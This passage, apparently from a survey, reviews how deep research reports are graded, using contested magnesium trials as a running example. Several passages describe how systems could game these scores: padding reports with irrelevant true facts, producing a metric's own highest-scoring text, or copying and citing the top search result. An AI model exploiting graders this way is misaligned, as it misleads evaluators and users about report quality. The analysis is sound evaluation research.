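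Writing nuggets by hand took the TREC assessors about two and a half hours per question, so Pradeep and colleagues had GPT-4o write the nuggets and look for them in the answers. This ranked systems in close to the same order as human assessment did. Tau was 0.727 against rankings where people did both steps, and 0.887 against rankings where people edited machine-written nuggets and did the matching. On single questions, average tau was only 0.36 to 0.54. When people edited the nuggets and the model did only the matching, agreement on single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. The model was evidently better at finding a fact in an answer than at deciding which facts the answer needed. On a contested question, experts may also disagree about which facts the answer needs.

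Some newer evaluations write each nugget as a question with a list of acceptable answers. In principle this suits disputed topics, because one question can have several answers, but the scoring rules often make it less suitable. In Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, any one listed answer earns full credit. If the question were whether magnesium reduces deaths and the list contained both "yes" and "no", a report that gave only one side would get full credit.

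Li and colleagues' system can require all the answers to a question instead of any one of them, but an earlier step asks a language model to remove answers that are "implausible or contradictory given the others in the set". This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it could also remove a minority finding before anyone scores a report. The instructions in *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) give the same label, "none", to a nugget that the answer contradicts and to one that it never mentions. A report that explains why it rejects the majority finding would therefore get no more credit for that nugget than a report that ignores it.

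*Super Research* (2026) tries to score balance directly. Its "objectivity score" measures whether a report expresses as much uncertainty as a reference graph of the evidence, and whether it divides its evidence between the sides in the same way. This would penalise a report that presents an unresolved dispute as settled. But someone has to decide how much uncertainty the graph should contain, and the reviewers in the magnesium experiment could not agree on that.

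### Citation lists as targets

A grader can also check whether a system found the right papers. The usual method is to give the system the topic or text of a published paper and count how many of that paper's references it finds. This takes little work because the reference list already exists, but it assumes that the list is a good one.

Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, tested that assumption on 250 computer science papers. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each paper and grade the relevance of its citations from 0 to 5. Only 51% of the papers' own citations scored 3 or more, the threshold for "moderately relevant". For lists of the same length from the two best automated systems, the figures were 86% and 88%.

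The gap depends heavily on the threshold, because another 38% of the authors' citations scored exactly 40, one grade below it. With a threshold of 40, about 90% of them would pass, compared with 98% or more of the citations from the two best systems.

The model's grades are also open to doubt. It was given only the title and abstract of each cited paper, not the sentence that cited it. Authors often cite a paper for software, a dataset or a standard method, which an abstract on another topic will not reveal. Sahu and colleagues accept that such citations can be legitimate, though they think authors' lists contain too many of them. They did not check the grades against human ratings. The grading also favoured the automated systems, which chose papers by comparing the same full text with the same titles and abstracts that the model used.

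Upadhyay and colleagues report that the best automated relevance judgements at TREC reached an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with human assessors. The TREC task used passages from web pages, so the figure does not transfer directly to citations, but it is another reason to be cautious about the unchecked 51%.

The evidence that social ties affect citation lists is firmer. About 5% of the authors' citations were to their own work or that of direct co-authors, compared with about 2% in the lists from the best systems. The same model rated these citations no less relevant than the others, so they account for little of the gap in relevance. In a divided field, though, co-authors are likely to be on the same side.

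Even a carefully chosen list is an uncertain standard for grading reports on a contested literature. Useem and colleagues found that reviews of the same question often include different trials, so a report that followed one review's selection criteria would lose marks if the grader used another review's list.

### Metrics that use no reference

Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) write in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that researchers have developed scores that need only the input and the text to be judged, because references are expensive to write and, for some tasks, it is unclear what they should contain. These scores are appealing for contested questions because nobody has to choose which review to use as the reference.

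Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that such a metric still contains a model answer, only a hidden one. A system that writes text can be described as a function that scores every possible output y for an input x, together with a search for the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also scores an output for a given input. There must therefore be some text that maximises it:

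y* = argmax M(x, y)

A system that produced y* for every input would get the best possible score, whatever the quality of y*.

Any grader has an ideal text in mind, including a cardiologist marking reports on magnesium. The quality of a metric's ideal matters, as does how far a text's score depends on resembling it. Deutsch and colleagues tested two reference-free metrics for translation and one for news summaries. They searched for texts that each metric scored highly, using simple methods such as generating several candidates and keeping the one that scored highest. These texts beat every competing system on the metric being tested, but were often average or worse according to metrics that used human references.

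Next, they used these high-scoring texts as reference answers and measured how closely the other systems' output resembled them. This resemblance correlated with the original metric's scores at an average of 0.95 and 0.92 for the two translation metrics and 0.88 for the summary metric. In effect, each metric was scoring systems by how closely their output resembled the texts that it scored highly.

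That output could be plainly wrong. In one example, a German sentence says a man is not ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover also means "tomcat", and one metric scored a translation in which he has "only one powerful cat" above the correct human translation.

The evidence that this bias distorts rankings is weaker. Deutsch and colleagues used other automated metrics, not people, to judge the quality of the texts they found. They also discuss work by Sweta Agrawal and colleagues, who studied one of the same translation metrics and found no sign that it ranked systems too highly for resembling its own output. In a large 2021 comparison of translation metrics, some reference-free metrics did better than those with references. This bias may do little harm when the output a metric would score highest is good.

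It does more harm when developers optimise for the score, since training a system on a metric amounts to a large search for y*. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose how a system behaves, and collecting human references to measure progress. That advice suits translation, where competent translators mostly agree on what a sentence means. A human reference on magnesium would bring in one reviewer's position, but anyone could read the reference and see that position, whereas a model's leanings are much harder to inspect.

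Similarity can also distort scores when a model writes the reference. When Li and colleagues used a Llama model to write nuggets, the tau correlation with the ranking based on human nuggets fell from 0.734 to 0.319. Ten of the submissions came from a system that had also used Llama to plan reports around nuggets, and their scores were greatly inflated. Li and colleagues think this overlap was the main cause of the drop. Using Claude, a model from a different family, avoided the problem.

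The most common reference-free method today is to ask a language model for a rating, such as 7 out of 10. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate answers to 5,000 prompts. The models rated each answer ten times, with some randomness in word choice. For the most consistent models, 70 to 80% of ratings matched the model's most frequent rating, compared with 40 to 50% for the least consistent.

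The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. GPT-4 had labeled one answer to each prompt as better and another as worse, and some models gave even the worse answers an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. Ties were common as a result. On a five-point scale, one large Llama model rated the better answer higher in 50.1% of cases and tied the two in 42.5%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27.1%.

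Girrbach and colleagues found a partial remedy. Before a model writes its rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number. If it gives 7 a probability of 0.4 and 8 a probability of 0.6, the grader can record the average, 7.6, instead of picking one at random. This gives the same result every time and far fewer ties, and it improved average accuracy by up to five percentage points. The models in the study had at most about 70 billion parameters and rated ordinary chat answers, so the best current models may be steadier. A stable rating can still be biased, however. If a model consistently gives higher marks to reports that reject magnesium, the averaged ratings will show the same preference with less noise.

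### What these scores can still catch

Reference-based scoring is most useful on contested questions when it checks for material that every side accepts as relevant. Supporters and opponents of magnesium both have to address ISIS-4, so a report that omits it has a serious gap, whatever it concludes. A list of nuggets could include the trial's size, its result and the timing of the treatment but leave out the verdict on whether magnesium works. Similarly, the trials that two conflicting reviews share would be a fairer target than either review's full list.

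Simple tools can do part of this. Wang and colleagues built a measure that extracts the patients, treatments and outcomes from a summary and from the reference, then counts the matches. Its correlation with annotators' judgments of whether these details agreed was modest, at 0.36, but the correlations for ROUGE and BERTScore were both close to zero. The measure could help flag a report that answers a question about the wrong patients.

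Coverage scores are a poor measure of reasoning. A report could list every claim from both sides without weighing them against each other and still get credit for every nugget, though TREC's 400-word limit makes this harder. Coverage scores can still detect many omissions. In the 2025 evaluation that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, the best system that human assessors checked fully covered only 39% of the vital nuggets.

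## Checking a report claim by claim

In a claim-level check, the grader splits the report into single statements and tests each one against evidence, so nobody has to write a model answer or choose a reference review. A grader using a list of nuggets instead checks whether the report contains what someone expected to find.

### Splitting, searching and labelling

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, call this procedure "decompose-then-verify" and describe it as the dominant way to check long machine-written texts. Suppose a report on magnesium contains these two sentences: "ISIS-4 covered 58,050 patients in 1,086 hospitals. It found no benefit, even in patients treated early." The grader works as follows:

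1. **Split the text.** A language model breaks the sentences into four claims, about the number of patients, the number of hospitals, the overall result and the result in patients treated early.
2. **Restore the context.** "It found no benefit" means little on its own, so the model rewrites it as "ISIS-4 found that intravenous magnesium did not reduce deaths after a heart attack".
3. **Retrieve evidence.** The grader looks for passages about each claim, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or through a web search.
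4. **Label each claim.** A language model reads the claim with the passages and decides whether they support it. Some graders also have labels for contradicted claims and for inconclusive evidence.
5. **Aggregate.** The grader combines the labels into a score.

The best-known version comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. Their score is a precision:

FActScore = claims that the knowledge source supports / all claims in the text

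Min and colleagues tested their score on short biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia. The ChatGPT of the time scored 58%. They chose biographies because the score depends on three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They write that the score does not apply to debatable facts or to sources that often conflict. None of the three assumptions holds for magnesium, because experts dispute what the trials support, the result of ISIS-4 matters far more than the number of hospitals, and the trials conflict.

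Precision also rewards brevity, since a report with one correct claim scores 100%. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues published SAFE, which searches Google instead of Wikipedia and adds a recall term. If a text makes T claims, the evidence supports S of them, and a complete answer should contain K supported claims, then:

precision = S / T

recall at K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K combines precision and recall with the same F1 formula as ROUGE. Recall depends on how many supported claims the text contains, not on which ones. The evaluator also has to choose K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K set to 64 and 66.4 with K set to 178.

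Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) pointed out in *VERISCORE* that both methods extract claims that don't need checking or can't be checked. SAFE, for example, split one description of Napoleon's house on St Helena into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with details such as its time and place. It gives the model up to three sentences before the one being split and one after, so that the model can resolve pronouns such as "it". Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

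VeriScore's filter removes advice and opinion, which makes sense for most text. But a recommendation such as "doctors should give magnesium early" is advice, so VeriScore might never score the part of a report that divided the eight reviewers in the magnesium experiment.

VeriScore would give the report's conclusion a verdict, but not a useful one. It accepts a claim only if no search result contradicts any part of it. A search on whether magnesium reduces deaths would find trials on both sides, so VeriScore would label the claim "inconclusive". Song and colleagues count both inconclusive and contradicted claims as "unsupported". "Magnesium reduces deaths" and "magnesium does not reduce deaths" could therefore both count as errors, while a report that described the trials and drew no conclusion would lose nothing. In their test, only seven of 320 claims had evidence on both sides, but the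 questions came from places like Reddit forums and requests for biographies, not from disputed research.

### What has changed since

Work from 2026 by Magomere and colleagues improves how text is split into claims. On the same test texts, the model they trained produced 8.1 claims on average, compared with 22.9 for FActScore's method. Before splitting a sentence, the model identifies relations such as cause, comparison and negation so that the claims preserve them. This helps with a sentence like "magnesium reduced deaths in the small trials but not in ISIS-4", whose main point is the contrast. The final verdicts were only about two percentage points more accurate than with VeriScore's prompt.

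*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, where a claim with many details fails if one of them is wrong. Its example is that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. TriQua scores the population, the year and the exclusion separately, so a claim with the wrong year loses a third of the credit instead of all of it. The same approach could separate an error about the dose of magnesium from an error about its effect.

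In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of training models to make fewer false statements. The choice of evidence source, K or judge affected the scores more than any of the training methods did. For example, checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers.

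Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It may reject a claim simply because the search found no evidence for it.

Amatya and colleagues also found that true but irrelevant claims earn full credit. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for models that answered at length. In one of the training methods, the reward was based on supported claims and rose with the number of irrelevant claims in the answer. A developer who trained a deep research system on such a score could expect it to pad its reports with safe facts.

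### Seven accurate trials and one missing one

Suppose a report describes seven small trials in which magnesium did well and gets every detail right, but never mentions ISIS-4. For simplicity, each trial counts as one claim and K is 8.

| What the report contains | Precision | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven small favourable trials | 7/7 = 1 | 0.93 |
| The same seven trials and ISIS-4 | 8/8 = 1 | 1 |
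| The same seven trials and a true sentence about magnesium mining | 8/8 = 1 | 1 |
| The same seven trials and a conclusion that the grader marks unsupported | 7/8 = 0.88 | 0.88 |

Leaving out ISIS-4 does not affect precision, because the formula counts only claims in the report. SAFE's recall term lowers the score slightly, but adding a sentence about mining would make up the loss just as well as adding the missing trial.

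Emphasis doesn't affect the score either. A report could give each small trial a full paragraph, mention ISIS-4 in half a sentence near the end, and still score 8/8, although most readers would conclude that magnesium works.

How a report weighs the trials against each other is even harder to score, because that judgment is spread across many claims. ISIS-4 had about 45 times as many patients as the seven trials that Teo and colleagues pooled, but a report might give it less weight because treatment began late. A grader can confirm the delay, but deciding whether it justifies the lower weight requires a view about how magnesium works. Even if the grader marks the final conclusion wrong, the precision score of a report with 100 claims would fall by only one percentage point.

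A claim-by-claim check can detect an omission if the report makes a general claim that the omitted evidence contradicts. For example, one search could refute the claim that every trial so far has favoured magnesium. But a report can mislead just as badly without such claims, and training a system on the score would reward it for leaving them out.

Min and colleagues acknowledge the problem even for biographies. Their example is a text about Mary I of England that is nearly all accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

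### Checking claims against their citations

Deep research reports cite their sources, so a grader can check each statement against the pages it cites instead of running a new search. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two standard measures. Both use a model to check whether a passage entails a statement, meaning that the statement must be true if the passage is.

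**Citation recall** is the share of statements that have at least one citation and whose cited passages, taken together, entail the statement.

**Citation precision** is the share of citations that are relevant to a properly supported statement. A citation is irrelevant if it does not entail the statement by itself and the other citations together still entail the statement. If all the citations together fail to support the statement, none of them counts as relevant.

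Suppose a report says LIMIT-2 found a smaller benefit than the earlier pooled trials, and cites the LIMIT-2 paper, the pooled analysis and a general guide to heart attack care. The first two support the comparison only together, so both are relevant, but the guide adds nothing. Citation recall for this statement is 1 and citation precision is 2/3.

A report can score well on these measures with very little research. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it gave almost perfect citation scores. They could catch this with other measures, including a comparison with known correct answers. A contested question has no such answers, so that comparison could not expose a report that copied the 1991 analysis of seven magnesium trials and cited it flawlessly.

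*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking a claim against its cited paper doesn't establish that the wider literature supports it, because the paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Citation checks also tend to miss statements without citations, which in these reports are often the ones that combine several sources. Huang and colleagues therefore built a verifier that searches beyond the report's references.

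One of their cases, taken from a standard set of scientific claims, is the claim that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The paper behind the claim supports it. The verifier rejected it because newer studies with longer follow-up had found somewhat more cardiovascular disease. But those studies also counted conditions such as high blood pressure, which many doctors would not call a serious event. The wider search found relevant evidence, but it also raised a dispute over what counts as a serious event, which would not have come up from the original paper alone.

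### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

Huang and colleagues needed correct labels to test a verifier, so they first examined whether specialists could supply them. They recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own area, and deep research systems wrote a report on each question. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The researchers sampled 40 claims per report, favouring claims that were important or likely to be wrong.

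About a quarter of the claims, 143 in all, were hidden tests with known answers. For 120 of these, the researchers took real sentences from the reports and introduced an error into each. In one they swapped the papers credited with two findings. In another they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300, and in a third they changed "among the factors" to "the primary factor". The other 23 were narrow, cited claims that the researchers had confirmed.

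Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. Only 23 of the hidden claims were sound, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were on altered claims.

Huang and colleagues then used a procedure that they call audit-then-score:

1. A verifier labels every claim in the current version of the benchmark.
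2. Where its label differs from the existing one, it submits its own label with reasons and evidence.
3. An auditor, here the specialist, compares these reasons with the existing ones and accepts the change if the new case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the verifier receives its score against that version.

Over three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger verifier, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 85% and finally to 90.9%. After the first audit they were more accurate than the verifier, which was right about 73% of the hidden claims, so they were not just copying it. They accepted the correction in 32 of the 40 cases where only the verifier had been right, and kept their own answer in 19 of the 23 cases where only they had been right.

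The study measures how hard it is to check a report, not how much experts disagree about a subject. Huang and colleagues told the students to avoid matters of opinion and questions that published sources could not settle, and chose or altered the hidden claims so that each had a definite answer. When the researchers later revealed how they had made these claims, the specialists confirmed 99.3% of the answers. By contrast, most of the reviewers in the magnesium experiment never changed their recommendation.

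Audit-then-score would be harder to use on the magnesium question because the auditor has to decide which side has the stronger reasons, and two competent cardiologists could disagree. Huang and colleagues consider it impractical to have several specialists check each claim, so the benchmark would probably record the view of whichever cardiologist did the audit. Others could at least read the published reasons and challenge that view.

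### The label "inconclusive" and the verifier's results

*DeepFact* has three labels for verifiable sentences: supported, contradictory and inconclusive. "Inconclusive" covers missing evidence and conflicting evidence with no clear resolution. One report called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. A specialist marked this inconclusive because recent reviews gave no basis for ranking it above the alternatives.

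"Inconclusive" is a sensible label for many contested claims. But in their main results, Huang and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, merge it with "contradictory", so each claim counts as either supported or unsupported. A defensible position in an open debate then gets the same mark as an invented statistic.

Their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, plans several searches, summarises the documents it finds and then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. The table compares it with other verifiers, all using the same language model, GPT-4.1.

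| Verifier | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | $1.16 |

With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2%. The older methods did badly mostly because they rejected too many supported claims. SAFE recognised only 41% of them and VeriScore 37%, because the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a document and missing from the short extracts search engines return. Reading whole documents costs more, at $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims.

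The comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval somewhat, because two versions of it challenged labels in the second and third audits, and specialists had already changed some labels in response. Huang and colleagues warn that repeated updates could tune a benchmark to a particular verifier. But DeepFact-Eval also matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, the older set that contains the ADHD claim, and it wasn't used to produce those labels.

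### The errors that claim checks catch

Claim checks are good at catching invented findings and misused sources. One report in the *DeepFact* study stated that 75% of American participants in a 2024 trial called PILLAR preferred injections to daily pills for preventing HIV. The trial was still running, and the press release the report cited did not mention it. Finding this error takes no expert judgment. Excluding the altered sentences, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. The researchers had deliberately sampled risky claims, so the rate for whole reports is probably lower.

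Checking claim by claim also works well for wrong numbers, provided the grader checks what the numbers mean. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a drug study in which a measurement fell. A machine-written report said the measurement rose, but FActScore gave it a perfect 1.00 because the figures matched the source. Another report correctly described a rise from 2.77 to 5.76 but scored zero because its wording did not match.

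*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces citation errors to their origin in three open-source deep research systems. Each system divides the work among several agents, which are separate runs of a language model with different tasks. Some search and summarise pages, others combine the results into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. In the table, a hallucination is a statement that the agent's own input does not fully support. Most of the other errors are missing or incomplete citations.

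| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Single-document summaries were the most reliable part, with errors in 0.9% of sampled sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, where one model summarised all the pages from a search together, the figure was 62%. The three systems also ran on different language models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap. Still, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found a similar pattern. Relative to how often each stage occurred, errors were much more common when systems made decisions and finalised their answers than when they retrieved information.

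Systems therefore seem to make many of their mistakes while combining sources, which is also when they have to weigh conflicting studies. Claim checks can find some of these mistakes, such as a lost citation or an invented figure, but they help less with shallow analysis. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) attributes 11% of the failures it classified to a lack of analytical depth.

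Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of another model's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% on 50 questions, with a standard error of about four points on each figure. A separate score for overall report quality hardly changed.

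## Detecting conflict between studies and one-sided reporting

Claim checks such as FActScore test each claim against a collection of documents, and a claim can pass with one supporting document even if a study in the same collection contradicts it. Some newer graders check for such conflicts, and others test whether a report presents both sides of a debate.

### ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, check each claim against one document at a time. A language model splits the report into claims and labels every pair of claim and document as "support", "contradict" or "irrelevant". A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores summarise the labels:

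CS-C = claims in conflict / all claims

CS-R = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents / (contradicting + supporting documents)

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. They penalise flat statements about points where the sources disagree. A claim that mentions the disagreement can avoid the penalty, because a document counts as support even if it supports only part of the claim. In one example, two documents recommend vaccination for everybody and two describe exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. A plain "yes, everyone should" conflicts with the documents that describe exceptions, but all four support an answer that recommends vaccination and mentions the exceptions.

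Liu and colleagues tested the labelling step on 2,293 claims with known labels. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether the documents conflicted for 93.5% of them. However, much of this test was easier than judging a scientific dispute. About half of the claims came from datasets with planted false passages, such as a wrong founding date for the University of Warsaw. Most of the claims without a conflict were paired with one supporting document and two about unrelated questions. Only 434 of the 2,293 claims came from real controversies on the web. The model was right on 91.7% of those, but it reported a conflict in 13 of the 79 that had none.

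The researchers also read 50 of the errors and traced 28 to mistakes in the test's labels. In another 11, a single document argued for both sides. A review article on magnesium would often do the same, so this kind of error may be more common with scientific sources.

Next, three models used the conflicting documents to write short reports on 100 contested topics. Some prompts didn't mention balance, some briefly asked the model to hedge, and some gave detailed rules for noting conflicts and attributing claims to their sources. The table gives the share of claims in conflict.

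| Model | No instruction | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The instructions barely helped, and the detailed rules lowered Qwen's score. Liu and colleagues suspect that the scoring method partly explains this. A model that follows the detailed rules writes sentences such as "A reports a benefit, but B reports none". If the grader splits this into two claims, another document may seem to contradict each of them. A report that reads as balanced could then score lower than a vague one.

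### Counting documents and weighing them

Suppose that a grader has eight documents about magnesium: seven small trials in which it reduced deaths, and ISIS-4, in which it did not.

| Claim in the report | Supporting | Contradicting | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium reduces deaths | 7 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Magnesium does not reduce deaths | 1 | 7 | 7/8 |
| Seven small trials found fewer deaths, but a much larger one did not | 8 | 0 | 0 |

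The third claim rightly gets the best score. But a report that takes a side scores much higher if it favors the small trials, only because there are more of them. If the ISIS-4 team had published the same result in seven papers, the first ratio would rise from 1/8 to 1/2 with no new patients.

The next table shows ISIS-4's share of the total weight by this count and in a meta-analysis, assuming that the small trials are the seven Teo and colleagues pooled and that they are equal in size.

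| Weighting | ISIS-4's share of the weight |
|---|---|
| One vote per document | 12.5% |
| Random-effects, with an illustrative τ² of 0.1 | about 43% |
| Fixed-effect | about 98% |

Counting documents gives ISIS-4 far too little weight under either pooling method. Cochrane's handbook warns reviewers against a similar practice, counting how many studies reached statistical significance. But better weights would not make the grader neutral, because it would have to pick one of the two pooling methods, and the choice between them is part of what experts dispute about magnesium.

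Cochrane distinguishes imprecision (random error) from bias (systematic error), and pooling weights reflect only precision. They cannot be used to detect that researchers left small trials with disappointing results unpublished.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores treat all documents equally, from authoritative references to conspiracy websites. When they gave models feedback about conflicts and asked them to reconsider their answers to multiple-choice questions, this corrected many more answers than it spoiled. But one case shows the risk of treating documents equally. A model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer after the feedback because several authoritative-looking documents stated that chewing was illegal too. Asking a model to rate the documents' trustworthiness first raised accuracy on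 the full set of questions only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

*CoVer* (2026) builds such ratings into the grader. A language model gives each piece of evidence several quality scores between 0 and 1, using cues such as the source's authority, and the system drops evidence that scores below a threshold. This should help filter out conspiracy websites. For the magnesium trials, though, the scores would be one more opinion about which trials to trust, and a reader would find them harder to question than a cardiologist's stated reasons.

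A single set of weights would also suit some fields better than others. In *GroundWork* (2026), an expert in law judged a case by how recent it was and how senior the court was, while an immunologist first checked whether a paper had passed peer review. A ranking by date would help the lawyer but would be a poor guide to the magnesium trials.

### One-sided answers to debate questions

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test of balance that does not compare sources with each other. They took 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out the arguments on each side of public controversies. A language model labelled each statement in an answer as pro, con or neutral. An answer counts as one-sided if it has no pro statements or no con statements. A one-sided answer counts as overconfident if its tone scores 5 out of 5 for confidence.

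The results describe the systems as they were on 27 August 2025. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models behind theirs.

| Deep research system | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Relevant statements per answer (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 124 |
| You.com | 63.1% | 19.6% | 24 |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 7 |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0% | 5 |

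The last column multiplies the average number of statements by the share the grader considered relevant, across the debate questions and 135 questions from specialists. It may partly explain the ranking, because one opposing statement is enough to pass, and an answer with more than a hundred relevant statements has many more chances to include one than an answer with three. The test would also pass an answer that makes a hundred points for one side and mentions the other in a single clause.

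In their methods, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe comparing the language model's judgments with people's on confidence (correlation 0.72) and on whether sources supported statements (0.62). They do not describe such a check for the pro and con labels, on which the one-sidedness figures depend.

The wording of the questions also matters. A system that simply answers one of them, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", will list reasons on one side, which may be what some users want. It is more worrying that GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to both a pro and a con version of the same question. Someone who asked only one version would get a long, cited report supporting whatever they had assumed.

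Newer measurements use different tests, so they cannot show whether one-sided answers have become less common. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) measured how far a slanted question shifts a model's answer on debate topics. When Claude Sonnet reasoned step by step before answering, the shift almost disappeared, even when the prompt contained evidence for or against the slant. This is encouraging, but the model only answered a prompt. A slanted question could still affect what a system searches for when it chooses its own sources.

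*Super Research* scored 12 systems on objectivity by comparing their reports with a reference graph of the evidence. Scores ranged from 30.3 out of 100 for Llama 3.3 70B, which relied on very few sources, to 36.5 for Perplexity's deep research system. Their coverage scores varied more, from 10 to 33. Either the systems are about equally bad at representing disagreement, or the objectivity score doesn't distinguish between them well.

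### Findings that differ without conflicting

All of these scores depend on recognising which statements oppose each other. One paper may report that a drug raises the level of a protein and another that the drug lowers it, but both can be right if the researchers used different doses, tissues or time points. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tests whether language models can work out which findings to compare.

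In one logic puzzle, pairs of laboratories have run the same experiment under the same conditions, so the true direction of each effect is the same in both. But a copying accident has reversed all the results in some laboratories' records, turning increases into decreases. If laboratories A and B report the same direction, either both records are reversed or neither is. If they report opposite directions, exactly one is reversed. If A agrees with B, B agrees with C, and A disagrees with C, these three constraints cannot all hold, so the best solution satisfies as many as possible.

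The full puzzle has 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. One solution satisfies 23 of them, a runner-up satisfies 22, and no other satisfies more than 21. The researchers hid the constraints in 44 short laboratory reports without identifying which experiments belong together. In one version, the runner-up fits expected biology better than the best solution does. In another, the researchers removed that advantage by reversing both reports of selected experiments, which leaves every constraint unchanged.

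The table shows how often each model found the best solution in 48 cases.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The constraints, stated directly | 90% | 96% |
| Reports in which biology favours the runner-up | 65% | 27% |
| Reports with no biological preference | 77% | 79% |
| Reports in which biology favours the runner-up, with a request to formalise the problem | 88% | 44% |
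| The same, with a sentence explaining that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

Both models could usually solve the puzzle itself. But Claude chose the runner-up in 71% of cases when biology favoured it, compared with 2% without the biological preference. The smaller change for GPT-5.6 Sol could easily have been chance. Adding one sentence about the pairs more than doubled Claude's success rate, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in identifying which findings to compare.

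A grader that labels documents as supporting or contradicting a claim has to make the same kind of decision. If the underlying model is biased towards the view that magnesium is useless, it may too readily dismiss a favourable trial as having tested a different dose or a different kind of patient. The experiment is only indirect evidence of this, because the laboratory reports were artificial. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped write them and proposed the "expected" biology, which nobody validated independently. Relying on expectations is not always a mistake, since a biologist who sees one surprising result may be right to suspect the record. Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that satisfying more constraints is always better science.

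### Conflicts that study conditions cannot explain

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tested models on published research. Their benchmark has 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts, and sorts the evidence into four states:

- **Compatible:** the relevant findings agree or complement each other.
- **Apparent conflict:** the findings seem to disagree, but the study conditions explain why. For example, one study found that a form of cholesterol increased the release of a protein in artery muscle cells, while another described reduced movement of that protein in a type of immune cell.
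- **Substantive conflict:** the findings disagree and the abstracts don't explain why. Some rat studies found that the hormone ANP stimulates the release of renin, for example, and others found that it inhibits it.
- **Insufficient evidence:** the abstracts do not answer the question.

Eight models often underestimated disagreement between studies. On average, they recognised 48% of apparent conflicts and 51% of substantive ones, and they mislabelled 35% of substantive conflicts as apparent. A grader that made this mistake would credit a report for resolving a conflict that is still unresolved.

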